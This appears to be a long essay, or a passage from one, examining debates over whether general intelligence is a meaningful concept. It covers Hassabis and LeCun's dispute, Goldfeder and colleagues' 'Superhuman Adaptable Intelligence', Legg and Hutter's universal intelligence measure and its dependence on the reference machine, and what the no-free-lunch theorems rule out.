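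Carrying out a program is also easier than discovering it. A person who follows a chess program with a pencil plays well because somebody else wrote the program, so the example doesn't show that people could learn to play that well by themselves. The ability to follow any set of instructions therefore doesn't establish Hassabis's stronger claim that brains can learn anything computable. Nor does it show that one system is more general than another. An ordinary phone with unlimited memory could also run any program, yet few people would call it as general as a brain.

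LeCun's answer, given in a conversation with James Manyika of Google, is that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). He used the General Problem Solver to illustrate the gap between theory and practice. He said its inventors thought it could solve any problem they could state as a search, but hadn't realised that most interesting searches take too long to finish. His example was the travelling salesman, who must visit each of a group of cities once and return home by the shortest route. For 20 cities there are about 61 quadrillion possible routes, and a computer checking a billion a second would need almost two years. For 30 cities it would need about 140 trillion years. Programs can do much better by exploiting the structure of the problem, which rather supports LeCun's point that efficiency depends on having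 assumptions that suit the task.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun and the podcast's co-host Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, gave a fuller reply to Hassabis in February 2026. They doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also deny confusing general with universal intelligence, and say that humans have neither. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence in Hassabis's sense to mean being able to adapt to any computable task, given the time and resources.

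This is a good answer to the Turing-machine argument, because an ability that a robot would need a trillion years to learn has no practical use. It does little to weaken a claim of wide but limited ability. Every finite system, including a chess program, an octopus and any machine that LeCun hopes to build, can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. If that makes humans specialised, then every other finite system is too, and we need another word to distinguish a person's range of abilities from a chess program's.

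### Not universal, but perhaps general

Goldfeder and colleagues think the claim that humans have general intelligence conflates two ideas. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, handling objects and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in whatever they choose, from medicine to plumbing to chess.

They reject the claim about ordinary adults on the grounds that such a person can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. But the claim was about the range of tasks an adult can do, not how well the adult does them. Feigenbaum and his colleagues drew the same distinction for programs, between generality and expertness. An adult who plays chess badly can still play chess. Counting tasks requires a pass mark, and if the pass mark for chess is beating a good program, no living person counts as able to play. But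 a chess program can't wash a cup at all, so the person has the wider range under any pass mark that lets people pass at a reasonable number of tasks.

They use Carlsen to argue against the claim about specialising. He represents the peak of human adaptation to chess, yet it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people adapt well only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". They also cite Moravec's paradox, that walking is hard for computers and chess comparatively easy, while the reverse is true for people. They argue that walking feels easy to us because our ancestors' survival depended on it.

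Moravec's paradox shows that evolution has shaped which tasks people find easy, but people can also learn very different tasks, such as calculus, which played no part in their ancestors' survival. Of Hassabis's two examples, the 747 is better evidence of this breadth than chess. People invented chess for their own amusement, so a sceptic may fairly say that people are good at games designed to suit them. The physics of flight was not designed to suit human minds, yet people learned enough of it to build the 747. Many other natural problems, such as predicting how proteins fold, were too hard until people had computers to help, so human abilities are broad but have large gaps.

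Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger point when they call the usual argument for human generality circular. Medicine, plumbing and chess are human occupations, so the fact that humans can do them shows little about how general human intelligence is. Any animal would do as well on a list of its own activities. A fair test of human breadth would need tasks chosen without regard to whether people can do them.

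It is still a mistake to infer that human intelligence is not general because it is not universal. "General" ordinarily means covering a wide range, not everything. A general hospital doesn't repair cars, and a general store may not sell pianos. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues similarly that even a highly capable AI system may fail at tasks that look obvious, and that such errors alone don't prove it lacks general intelligence. Nor does excellent performance on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, prove that a system has broad abilities. By the same reasoning, a chess program's victory over a person doesn't show that human intelligence is narrow or that the program's is broad.

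### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues apply their view of humans to published definitions of AGI. They say a useful definition must be *feasible*, meaning that some system could in theory satisfy it; *internally consistent*, so that anything described as general really is general; and *assessable*, with a clear way of measuring progress.

Goldfeder and colleagues judge Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, to be infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They also consider a definition by Morris and colleagues (2024) infeasible, which requires human-level performance or better on a wide range of tasks. They call three other definitions inconsistent. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and Hassabis requires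 a system that can do almost any cognitive task people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues object to both because human abilities are not general, and add that Hassabis leaves out physical tasks. Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 by how efficiently a system acquires skills, but they say he contradicts himself by calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense".

Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, twice in their table of failures. In one row, they credit it to Morris and colleagues and call it inconsistent because it covers only work of economic value. In the other, they call it impossible to assess because testing it would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks. They do note that some definitions fail in more than one way.

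Goldfeder and colleagues argue that general intelligence is infeasible because a finite amount of energy, divided among infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. But tasks overlap, so they don't each need a separate share. A child who learns to count can use the skill in a shop, a kitchen and a card game without learning it three times. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Legg and Hutter were also proposing a measure, and a measure can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. Physicists use a temperature scale that starts at absolute zero, although they can't cool anything to exactly that temperature.

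A bigger difficulty is that no definition of AGI could pass the tests for both feasibility and consistency. Goldfeder and colleagues call a definition infeasible if it covers every task, and inconsistent if it covers fewer, because it then isn't truly general. The failures in their table therefore follow from taking "general" to mean "universal", an assumption Hassabis disputes.

### Is the quarrel only about a word?

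Yann LeCun sometimes says that human intelligence is specialised. He told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". Commenters on the discussion site LessWrong, in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, had noticed the same objection in his earlier remarks. One of them described the reasonable version of his position as a purely terminological complaint, since a machine that surpassed people in every domain where people are intelligent would meet most definitions of AGI.

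Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a field. They think a false idea of generality makes it harder to see how to build a capable system. They also think it narrows the goal, because researchers who take humans to be general will try to imitate humans and neglect useful abilities that humans lack.

The worry about narrowing is reasonable. A laboratory that aims to match an educated adult might well overlook a valuable task that no adult can do. But it could correct this by aiming for a wider range than the human one and still call the goal general. The claim about hidden methods is weaker. LeCun favours *world models*, systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions, but Goldfeder and colleagues say their goal doesn't dictate a particular architecture. A researcher could call humans specialised and still prefer large language models.

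LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about when human-level AI will arrive and how to build it, and agreeing to use that term would not settle either question. On the podcast, LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional. Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, which reports his remarks at Google's 2026 developer conference.

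### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) in place of AGI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. It doesn't need to have all these skills at once or from the start. They measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

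Measuring how fast a system learns spares examiners from testing an ever-growing list of skills, but the result depends on whether speed is measured by time or by amount of practice. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, against Chollet as evidence of how fast a machine can learn. The program surpassed all human players within three days, during which it played nearly five million games against itself. It learned in less time than any person could, but it needed more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

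Examiners also need to know what a system has already learned. A robot that has practised ironing shirts for a year may learn to iron trousers in a minute, while one that has never seen an iron may take a day. The difference doesn't show that the first robot is better at learning. Chollet's 2019 definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience, but the measure of speed that Goldfeder and colleagues propose does not.

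It is also unclear which tasks SAI covers. The main definition includes *any* task that humans can do, such as yodelling or peeling an orange in one piece. In their summary of the paper, Goldfeder and colleagues write "anything important that we can do", which might exclude peeling an orange. Both versions use human ability as the standard, although Goldfeder and colleagues object elsewhere to tying benchmarks to human performance.

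Tasks that humans can't do must have utility to count. Goldfeder and colleagues added this condition to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks, and they acknowledge that they haven't defined utility. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria, but leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument.

The question of what utility means isn't separate if SAI has to pass its proponents' own test of being assessable. Suppose one machine quickly learns to detect tiny price differences between financial markets, and another quickly learns to tell what a baby needs from its cry, better than any parent can. The trading machine probably makes more progress towards SAI if utility means economic value, but the baby machine may be ahead if utility means what most people agree is worth having. Two examiners could therefore measure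 both machines' learning speeds perfectly and still disagree about which was closer to the goal.

SAI therefore leaves its range of tasks open, like most of the definitions it is meant to replace. If utility means economic value, then outside the human domain SAI is limited in much the same way as OpenAI's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject partly because it covers only economically valuable work. They can fairly answer that they don't claim SAI is general, so it isn't inconsistent in the same way. They could add that a goal can guide research even if nobody has settled exactly which tasks it includes. But someone who uses "general" to mean a wide range of human tasks can say the same about AGI.

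## The view that general intelligence is real and comes in degrees

People who accept that no mind can do everything may still hold that some minds are more general than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't play Go or even draughts. The method behind AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, was more general. Variants of it broke records at chess and learned to play Atari video games, but they couldn't buy milk from a shop. People can buy milk, and they have also built moon rockets, even though their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

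Yudkowsky and Soares judge generality by how much a system learns, not by how much it knows, since nobody is born knowing how to build a rocket and people must have learned it. They compare two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware shop, the grocer and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town and would do better at designing another town's streets. An examiner could detect the difference by asking both women to find a few addresses they have never visited, without listing every address in town.

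Yudkowsky and Soares call an intelligence more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they admit that they can't quantify environments in the way a formal definition would need. Deep Blue and AlphaGo's successors are still easy to compare, because the later programs learned chess as well as other games. Deep Blue can't get a higher overall score on chess, Go and Atari, however the games are weighted. A person and an octopus are harder to compare, since each can do things the other can't.

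### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a mathematical form to each part of the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one head earns only 18 cents a round on average and guessing two earns 81, so an agent that notices the bias does much better than one that doesn't.

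An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent, described by its policy, and Υ(π) is its score. E is the set of all environments a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, and μ is any one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024.

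Since the environments on an endless list can't all count equally, Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones. They follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments have the most weight.

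An intelligent agent won't do well every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned the pattern and says yes, but this time the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who still hadn't seen the pattern might have said no and lived. The intelligent player's answer was intelligent given what he knew, so a fair measure of intelligence has to average over many environments.

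Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess counts for little when it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

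Legg and Hutter were less sure how well humans would score overall. Much of the brain processes information from the senses, so they thought some learning algorithms might do as well as a person. Later evidence gave this some support. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) mentions a test in small artificial environments where people did no better than a simple table-based learner. So Legg and Hutter's case for general intelligence doesn't rest on humans being a good example of it.

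### A criterion of success in every environment

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence includes every computable domain, so nobody has to choose one, but it still requires a criterion of success. Every environment in the sum supplies a reward, which makes it a task. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they say this intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Their measure therefore supports the view that general intelligence is success across every task, not the view that it needs no criterion of success.

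It also answers Weinbaum and Veitas's objection that a universal goal would have an agent pursue clean plates and dirty plates at once. In Legg and Hutter's sum, these goals belong to separate environments, and the agent has to learn from its rewards which one it is in. The drawback is that an agent may score low either because it was bad at the task or because it was slow to discover what the task was. Legg and Hutter note that psychologists have the same difficulty with animals, which they can train with food but can't instruct.

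Legg and Hutter also concede that the real universe doesn't provide rewards. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interpreted the state of the world and rewarded the agent accordingly. A household robot's owners or maker would have to provide that system.

### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure length on a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, but there are infinitely many such machines. Legg and Veness explain that on a machine resembling the programming language Lisp, environments built from lists would have short programs and so more weight. On a machine resembling Prolog, a language based on logical rules, environments with a logical structure would get more weight.

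Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each. On a second machine, the program lengths of A and B are swapped.

| | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Program length and weight, first machine | Program length and weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 1 | 0.6 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
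| Environment B | 0 | 0.6 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| Environment C | 0 | 0.6 | 5 bits, 1/32 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
| Specialist's score | | | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Generalist's score | | | about 0.244 | about 0.244 |

The specialist narrowly beats the generalist on the first machine and loses badly to it on the second, though neither agent has changed. The generalist's score stays the same because it does equally well everywhere.

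Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. They relied partly on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines changes each program's length by at most a fixed number of bits. This matters little for a program of a billion bits, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of about 10^30. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments below that level. A difference of 100 bits between machines could therefore reorder nearly all the environments that determine the score.

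Hibbard proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that a machine can favour any chosen environment. His machine runs that environment when given the one-bit program "1", and runs any other only when the program begins with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has half of the greatest possible total weight, and the combined weight of all the others can be made arbitrarily small. If the chosen environment is chess, the "universal intelligence" score measures little besides skill at chess.

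### Leike and Hutter's negative results

Hutter, one of the measure's two inventors, took this much further with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent scores higher than AIXI if AIXI and the test use the same reference machine.

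Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can score close to the minimum if it uses a different machine from the test. For example, its machine might give a very short program to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then withholds all reward for ever. AIXI would then do nothing as long as it expected at least some small reward for doing nothing, so it would never discover that acting would not end its rewards. The same method can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however poor.

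The test can also be set up so that an ordinary AIXI scores badly. Leike and Hutter define an environment that gives no reward, ever, if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever if it is any other. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

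Each of these proofs uses a machine designed around a particular agent, so the results don't show that two ordinary programming languages would give very different rankings. It is still hard to find a rule that excludes the rigged machines. Requiring that a machine and an ordinary one can each imitate the other with a short interpreter would not exclude them all. For example, a machine that keeps AIXI passive whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the full reward can run the ordinary machine's programs after a prefix of at most 10 bits. The interpreter in the other direction is longer if the favoured policy is complicated, but doing nothing is a simple policy, so this interpreter can be short too. Leike and Hutter add that applying the rule requires first choosing an ordinary machine, which is the choice the rule was meant to settle.

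Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by asking how easily universal machines simulate one another. If the probabilities of moving from machine to machine settled into a stable distribution, the machines with the highest probabilities in it could count as the simplest. He proved that no such distribution exists.

Another approach keeps only the conclusions that are true on every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as standard practice in algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with program length. But it leaves no useful rankings of agents. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Wherever two agents first act differently, one environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and another rewards the second's. Hibbard's construction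 can then give either environment most of the weight, so either agent can rank higher.

This limits the informal argument too. AlphaGo's successors beat Deep Blue under any weighting of chess, Go and Atari. Across all computable environments, however, the ranking depends on the weighting, because some environments reward only Deep Blue's moves.

### Measuring a quantity nobody can compute

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate the score, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. To be certain that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will ever stop.

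Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although they can check for only some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Similarly, Legg and Hutter would keep universal intelligence as the ideal and look for better approximations to it.

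Legg and Veness built such a test. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and treated each as an environment. They discarded programs that took too long to respond and ran each of the others twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. For most agents they used 10,000 samples. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, from the random agent at the bottom, through several simple learners, to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, at the top. MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not rank first in shorter trials. Small changes to the machine that ran the programs made no real difference to the results.

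This shows that a weighted sum over random environments can rank some real agents sensibly. But Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one language. Apart from the random agent, they tested only general-purpose learners of varying power, and no specialists like Deep Blue, whose ranks are the most likely to change with the machine.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the uncomputable sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score from 0 to 1. This makes the measure computable, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights.

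Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the standard replies to the two problems also conflict when applied to Solomonoff induction, the prediction method from which Legg and Hutter took their weights. Defenders answer the objection that its predictions depend on the choice of machine by saying that predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that it can't be computed by pointing to computable approximations. But these approximations don't always converge, so a defender can't rely on both replies at once. The first reply is also weak for agents, because an agent that avoids acting because it expects harm will never gather the data that would correct it.

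### Is the weighting a hidden choice of domain?

The case for universal intelligence depends on whether preferring simplicity is neutral. Hutter has defended the preference in other work. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says that Turing machines provide a "universal and essentially objective measure of simplicity", and Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that one universal bias can succeed in all interesting domains. But *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which approves of judging decisions across many environments, rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, questions whether Solomonoff's theory gives the razor any foundation.

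Hibbard objects that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas the environments in an intelligence test are questions. He suggests that longer programs are harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more. Legg and Hutter had already distinguished complexity from difficulty. A complicated environment may give the full reward whatever the agent does, so giving more weight to long programs wouldn't reliably favour hard tasks. The weights also can't rise for ever, because across an infinite set of environments they must eventually shrink towards zero. Hibbard's suggestion could still work over a limited range, and it would produce a different ranking.

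In practice, a simple reference machine gives most of the weight to short abstract puzzles. Legg and Veness say the emphasis would fall on small mathematical and logical problems, rather like those in some IQ tests. A program that simulated a kitchen would be very long, and every 10 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a thousand. Even superb housework could therefore add almost nothing to a robot's score. The measure excludes no domain, but it favours one kind of task so heavily that the weighting has much of the effect of choosing a domain.

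Several proposals accept this and choose the weights openly. Hibbard suggests a machine based on an ordinary numerical programming language, since people describe the physical world largely in numbers. Legg and Veness consider a very complex machine that closely resembles the real world, so that each challenge is about as likely in the test as in real life. They also mention a moderately complex one, which might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. It also reports that Ray Solomonoff, who invented the underlying theory, found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, and he thought some subjectivity was desirable and necessary.

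*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model as the reference machine for a test in which AI systems continue sequences. A program is a phrase in ordinary language, and its length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to the wording given the sequence. One example begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is a short program for a language model, but a bare Turing machine would need a good deal of geography spelled out first. The difficulty measure also includes the time the model takes to reach the answer, which makes it a computable alternative to Kolmogorov complexity. Across twelve language models, performance fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Hernández-Orallo says the method ties the representations to human culture. This makes the test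 reasonable for systems that will work with people, but it also means the test isn't neutral.

Legg and Hutter have become more flexible. They co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that places human-level and more advanced AI on a continuum of universal intelligence. The report says that its use of the score is "not literal" and that readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad can restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". On this narrower set, "general" means covering a wide range of tasks, not all of them, as it did in Hassabis's reply to LeCun. Genewein and colleagues warn that strictly limiting the tasks would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI, and accept that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks.

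The weighting is therefore a choice about which tasks matter, and no mathematical result determines it. But once the weights are stated, generality can come in degrees, and some comparisons hold under many different weights. For example, Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, so we could score Deep Blue 3.5/6 for chess and Kasparov 2.5/6. If Kasparov averages half marks on all other tasks and Deep Blue scores zero, Deep Blue comes out ahead only when chess has more than three-quarters of the weight.

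## What the no-free-lunch theorems do and do not rule out

Critics of the concept of general intelligence often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning and, with William Macready, for optimisation. Chollet cited one of them in arguing that human intelligence is specialised, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite them against any definition of AGI that covers every computable task. The theorems concern average performance over all possible problems, weighted equally. How much they rule out depends on whether that average is relevant to the problems people and robots face.

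### Three mugs and eight rules

Suppose a robot has to learn which of three mugs are safe in the dishwasher. Each mug is either safe or not, so there are eight possible rules, from "all safe" to "none safe". The owner tells the robot whether the red and blue mugs are safe, and the robot has to guess about the green one. Whatever the owner says, exactly two rules still fit, one in which the green mug is safe and one in which it isn't.

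One way to guess is to repeat the last label, so the green mug gets the same answer as the blue one. The table shows how well this method performs under three sets of weights.

| Red | Blue | Green | "Repeat the last label" | Equal weights | Constant rules favoured | Alternating rules favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
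| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Yes | No | No | Right | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| No | No | No | Right | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Chance of being right | | | | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With equal weights, every way of guessing is right half the time, including the method and "reverse the last label", because the two remaining rules are always equally likely.

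But mugs often come in sets, so the owner might give the two constant rules a weight of 1/4 each and the other six 1/12 each. Repeating the last label is then right two-thirds of the time, and no other method does better. If the owner gives the extra weight to the alternating rules instead, the same method is right only a third of the time, so uneven weights help a learner only if its guesses fit the rules with more weight.

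### The theorems for learning and search

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that all learning algorithms have the same expected error if every possible rule has equal weight. The reference site *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists the result's other conditions: the labels contain no errors, a learner's score is the share of its answers that are wrong, and only inputs outside its training data count.

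*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple version by counting. With n inputs and k possible labels, there are k^n rules. After a learner has seen the labels of m inputs, k^(n−m) rules still fit, and they are split equally among the k possible labels for any unseen input. For the mugs, n is 3, k is 2 and m is 2, which leaves two rules, one for each label.

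In their own example, the inputs and labels are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. Most people would say 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits the examples and sends 0 to 9, if we add or subtract 19 until each result is between 0 and 18. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three examples, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible answers.

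Wolpert concluded that cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms, does no better than its opposite when averaged over all possible rules. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, trains each algorithm on the rest and picks the one that best predicts the part held back. *Anti-cross-validation* picks the worst. Both procedures turn data into predictions, so both count as learning algorithms and the theorems apply to both. Scientists still prefer cross-validation, and Wolpert (2020) concedes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that it is difficult to construct a problem on which anti-cross-validation does better.

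Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a matching theorem for search, where the aim is to find a good option by trying some of them. For any two search algorithms 𝒜 and ℬ:

Σ E(Φ | f, m, 𝒜) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, ℬ), summed over every f

Here f is a problem, which assigns a value to each option, and m is the number of different options the algorithm 𝒜 has tried. The expression E(Φ | f, m, 𝒜) is the algorithm's expected performance by any measure Φ that depends only on the values it found. There must be finitely many options and possible values. Computing time does not count toward performance, and trying the same option twice counts as one try.

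A robot might be allowed to bake three loaves to find the best of ten oven temperatures. If every assignment of quality to temperature is equally likely, a good loaf at 190°C is no evidence about 200°C, and the robot might as well choose at random. In a real oven, similar temperatures give similar loaves, so it helps to try temperatures near one that gave a good loaf.

All search algorithms also perform equally well on average under some non-uniform distributions. If a spoon is equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, a robot that never opens a drawer twice will open an average of 5.5 drawers to find it, whatever order it chooses. This distribution is far from uniform over all possible kitchens, since it excludes those with no spoon or more than one.

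The algorithms also tie only in their total performance across all problems. One may beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose on many others, but always narrowly. Wolpert and Macready call this a *head-to-head* distinction and suggest it might matter to someone choosing between the two.

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to specialists as much as to generalists. When all possible rules are weighted equally, a program trained for one domain has the same expected error on unseen inputs as a program trained for many, or as a coin flip. The theorems show that a learner needs assumptions that fit its problems in order to succeed, but those assumptions can be as narrow as "mugs in this house come in sets" or as broad as "similar things behave similarly". Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, suspect that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how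 they had violated the theorems' "iron-clad bounds". Most of those authors could reply that the bounds apply to an average over all possible problems, which they hadn't taken.

### More rules than any mind can hold

Another argument against all-purpose minds is about storage and needs no weights. Suppose n yes/no facts describe each item a robot might meet, such as whether a mug has a handle, a chip or a metal rim. There are then 2^n possible items. A rule answers yes or no for each item, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules. With three facts, there are 256 rules. With fifty, there are about 1.1 × 10^15 items, and specifying an arbitrary rule takes one bit per item, or about 140 terabytes.

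A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states, so it can represent at most 2^N rules. A machine with 10^15 bits has nearly nine-tenths of the memory needed to store any rule about fifty facts, yet it could represent only about one such rule in 2^(1.26 × 10^14). Adding memory doesn't help for long, because each extra fact doubles the requirement. With 300 facts, the number of bits needed exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

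Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions, and no machine could learn every rule either. But it is much less clear that people lose anything by this, because almost all the rules that don't fit in a memory are arbitrary lists of answers. A rule that gives an answer for every one of the 10^15 items can still fit in a sentence, such as "Yes if an odd number of the fifty facts are true."

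Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the bound that makes "almost all" precise. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of n − k bits or less, so at most one string in 2^(k−1) has a program at least k bits shorter than itself. For k = 20, that is fewer than one string in 500,000. A robot could follow an arbitrary rule only by looking up each answer, and its owner would have to supply them all.

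Most possible items will never turn up either. A kitchen is unlikely to contain a mug with three handles and no base, for example. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) gives a bound on how much training data is enough. The bound depends on the Rényi entropy of the inputs, which measures how widely they are spread, and it can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs. The paper also proves a no-free-lunch theorem for uneven distributions of inputs, so learning needs less data when the inputs are concentrated, but it still needs assumptions.

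### Problems with patterns

Goldblum and colleagues mainly reply to the theorems that the world's problems do not come from a uniform distribution. They tested this by compressing labels. A million yes/no labels take a million bits to write out. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of its predictions and is right 90% of the time, a standard coding method can compress the labels to about 469,000 bits, which anyone with the model can decode. If the model takes 100,000 bits, the total is 569,000. Labels drawn uniformly at random could almost never be compressed this much.

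Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of two well-known collections of small photographs, and of most of the data tables they tried, to well below their original size. This let them reject with extremely high confidence the idea that the labels were random.

Goldblum and colleagues then gave image-processing neural networks tables of data on subjects such as clicks and airline delays, with each column turned into one pixel of an artificial picture. These networks are designed on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, which is meaningless for the columns of a table, but they still predicted well on new rows. This is the researchers' best evidence for a general ability to learn, because something broader must have made up for the wrong specialised assumption. They attribute the success to a preference for simple rules. A mathematical guarantee based only on how far each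 trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy.

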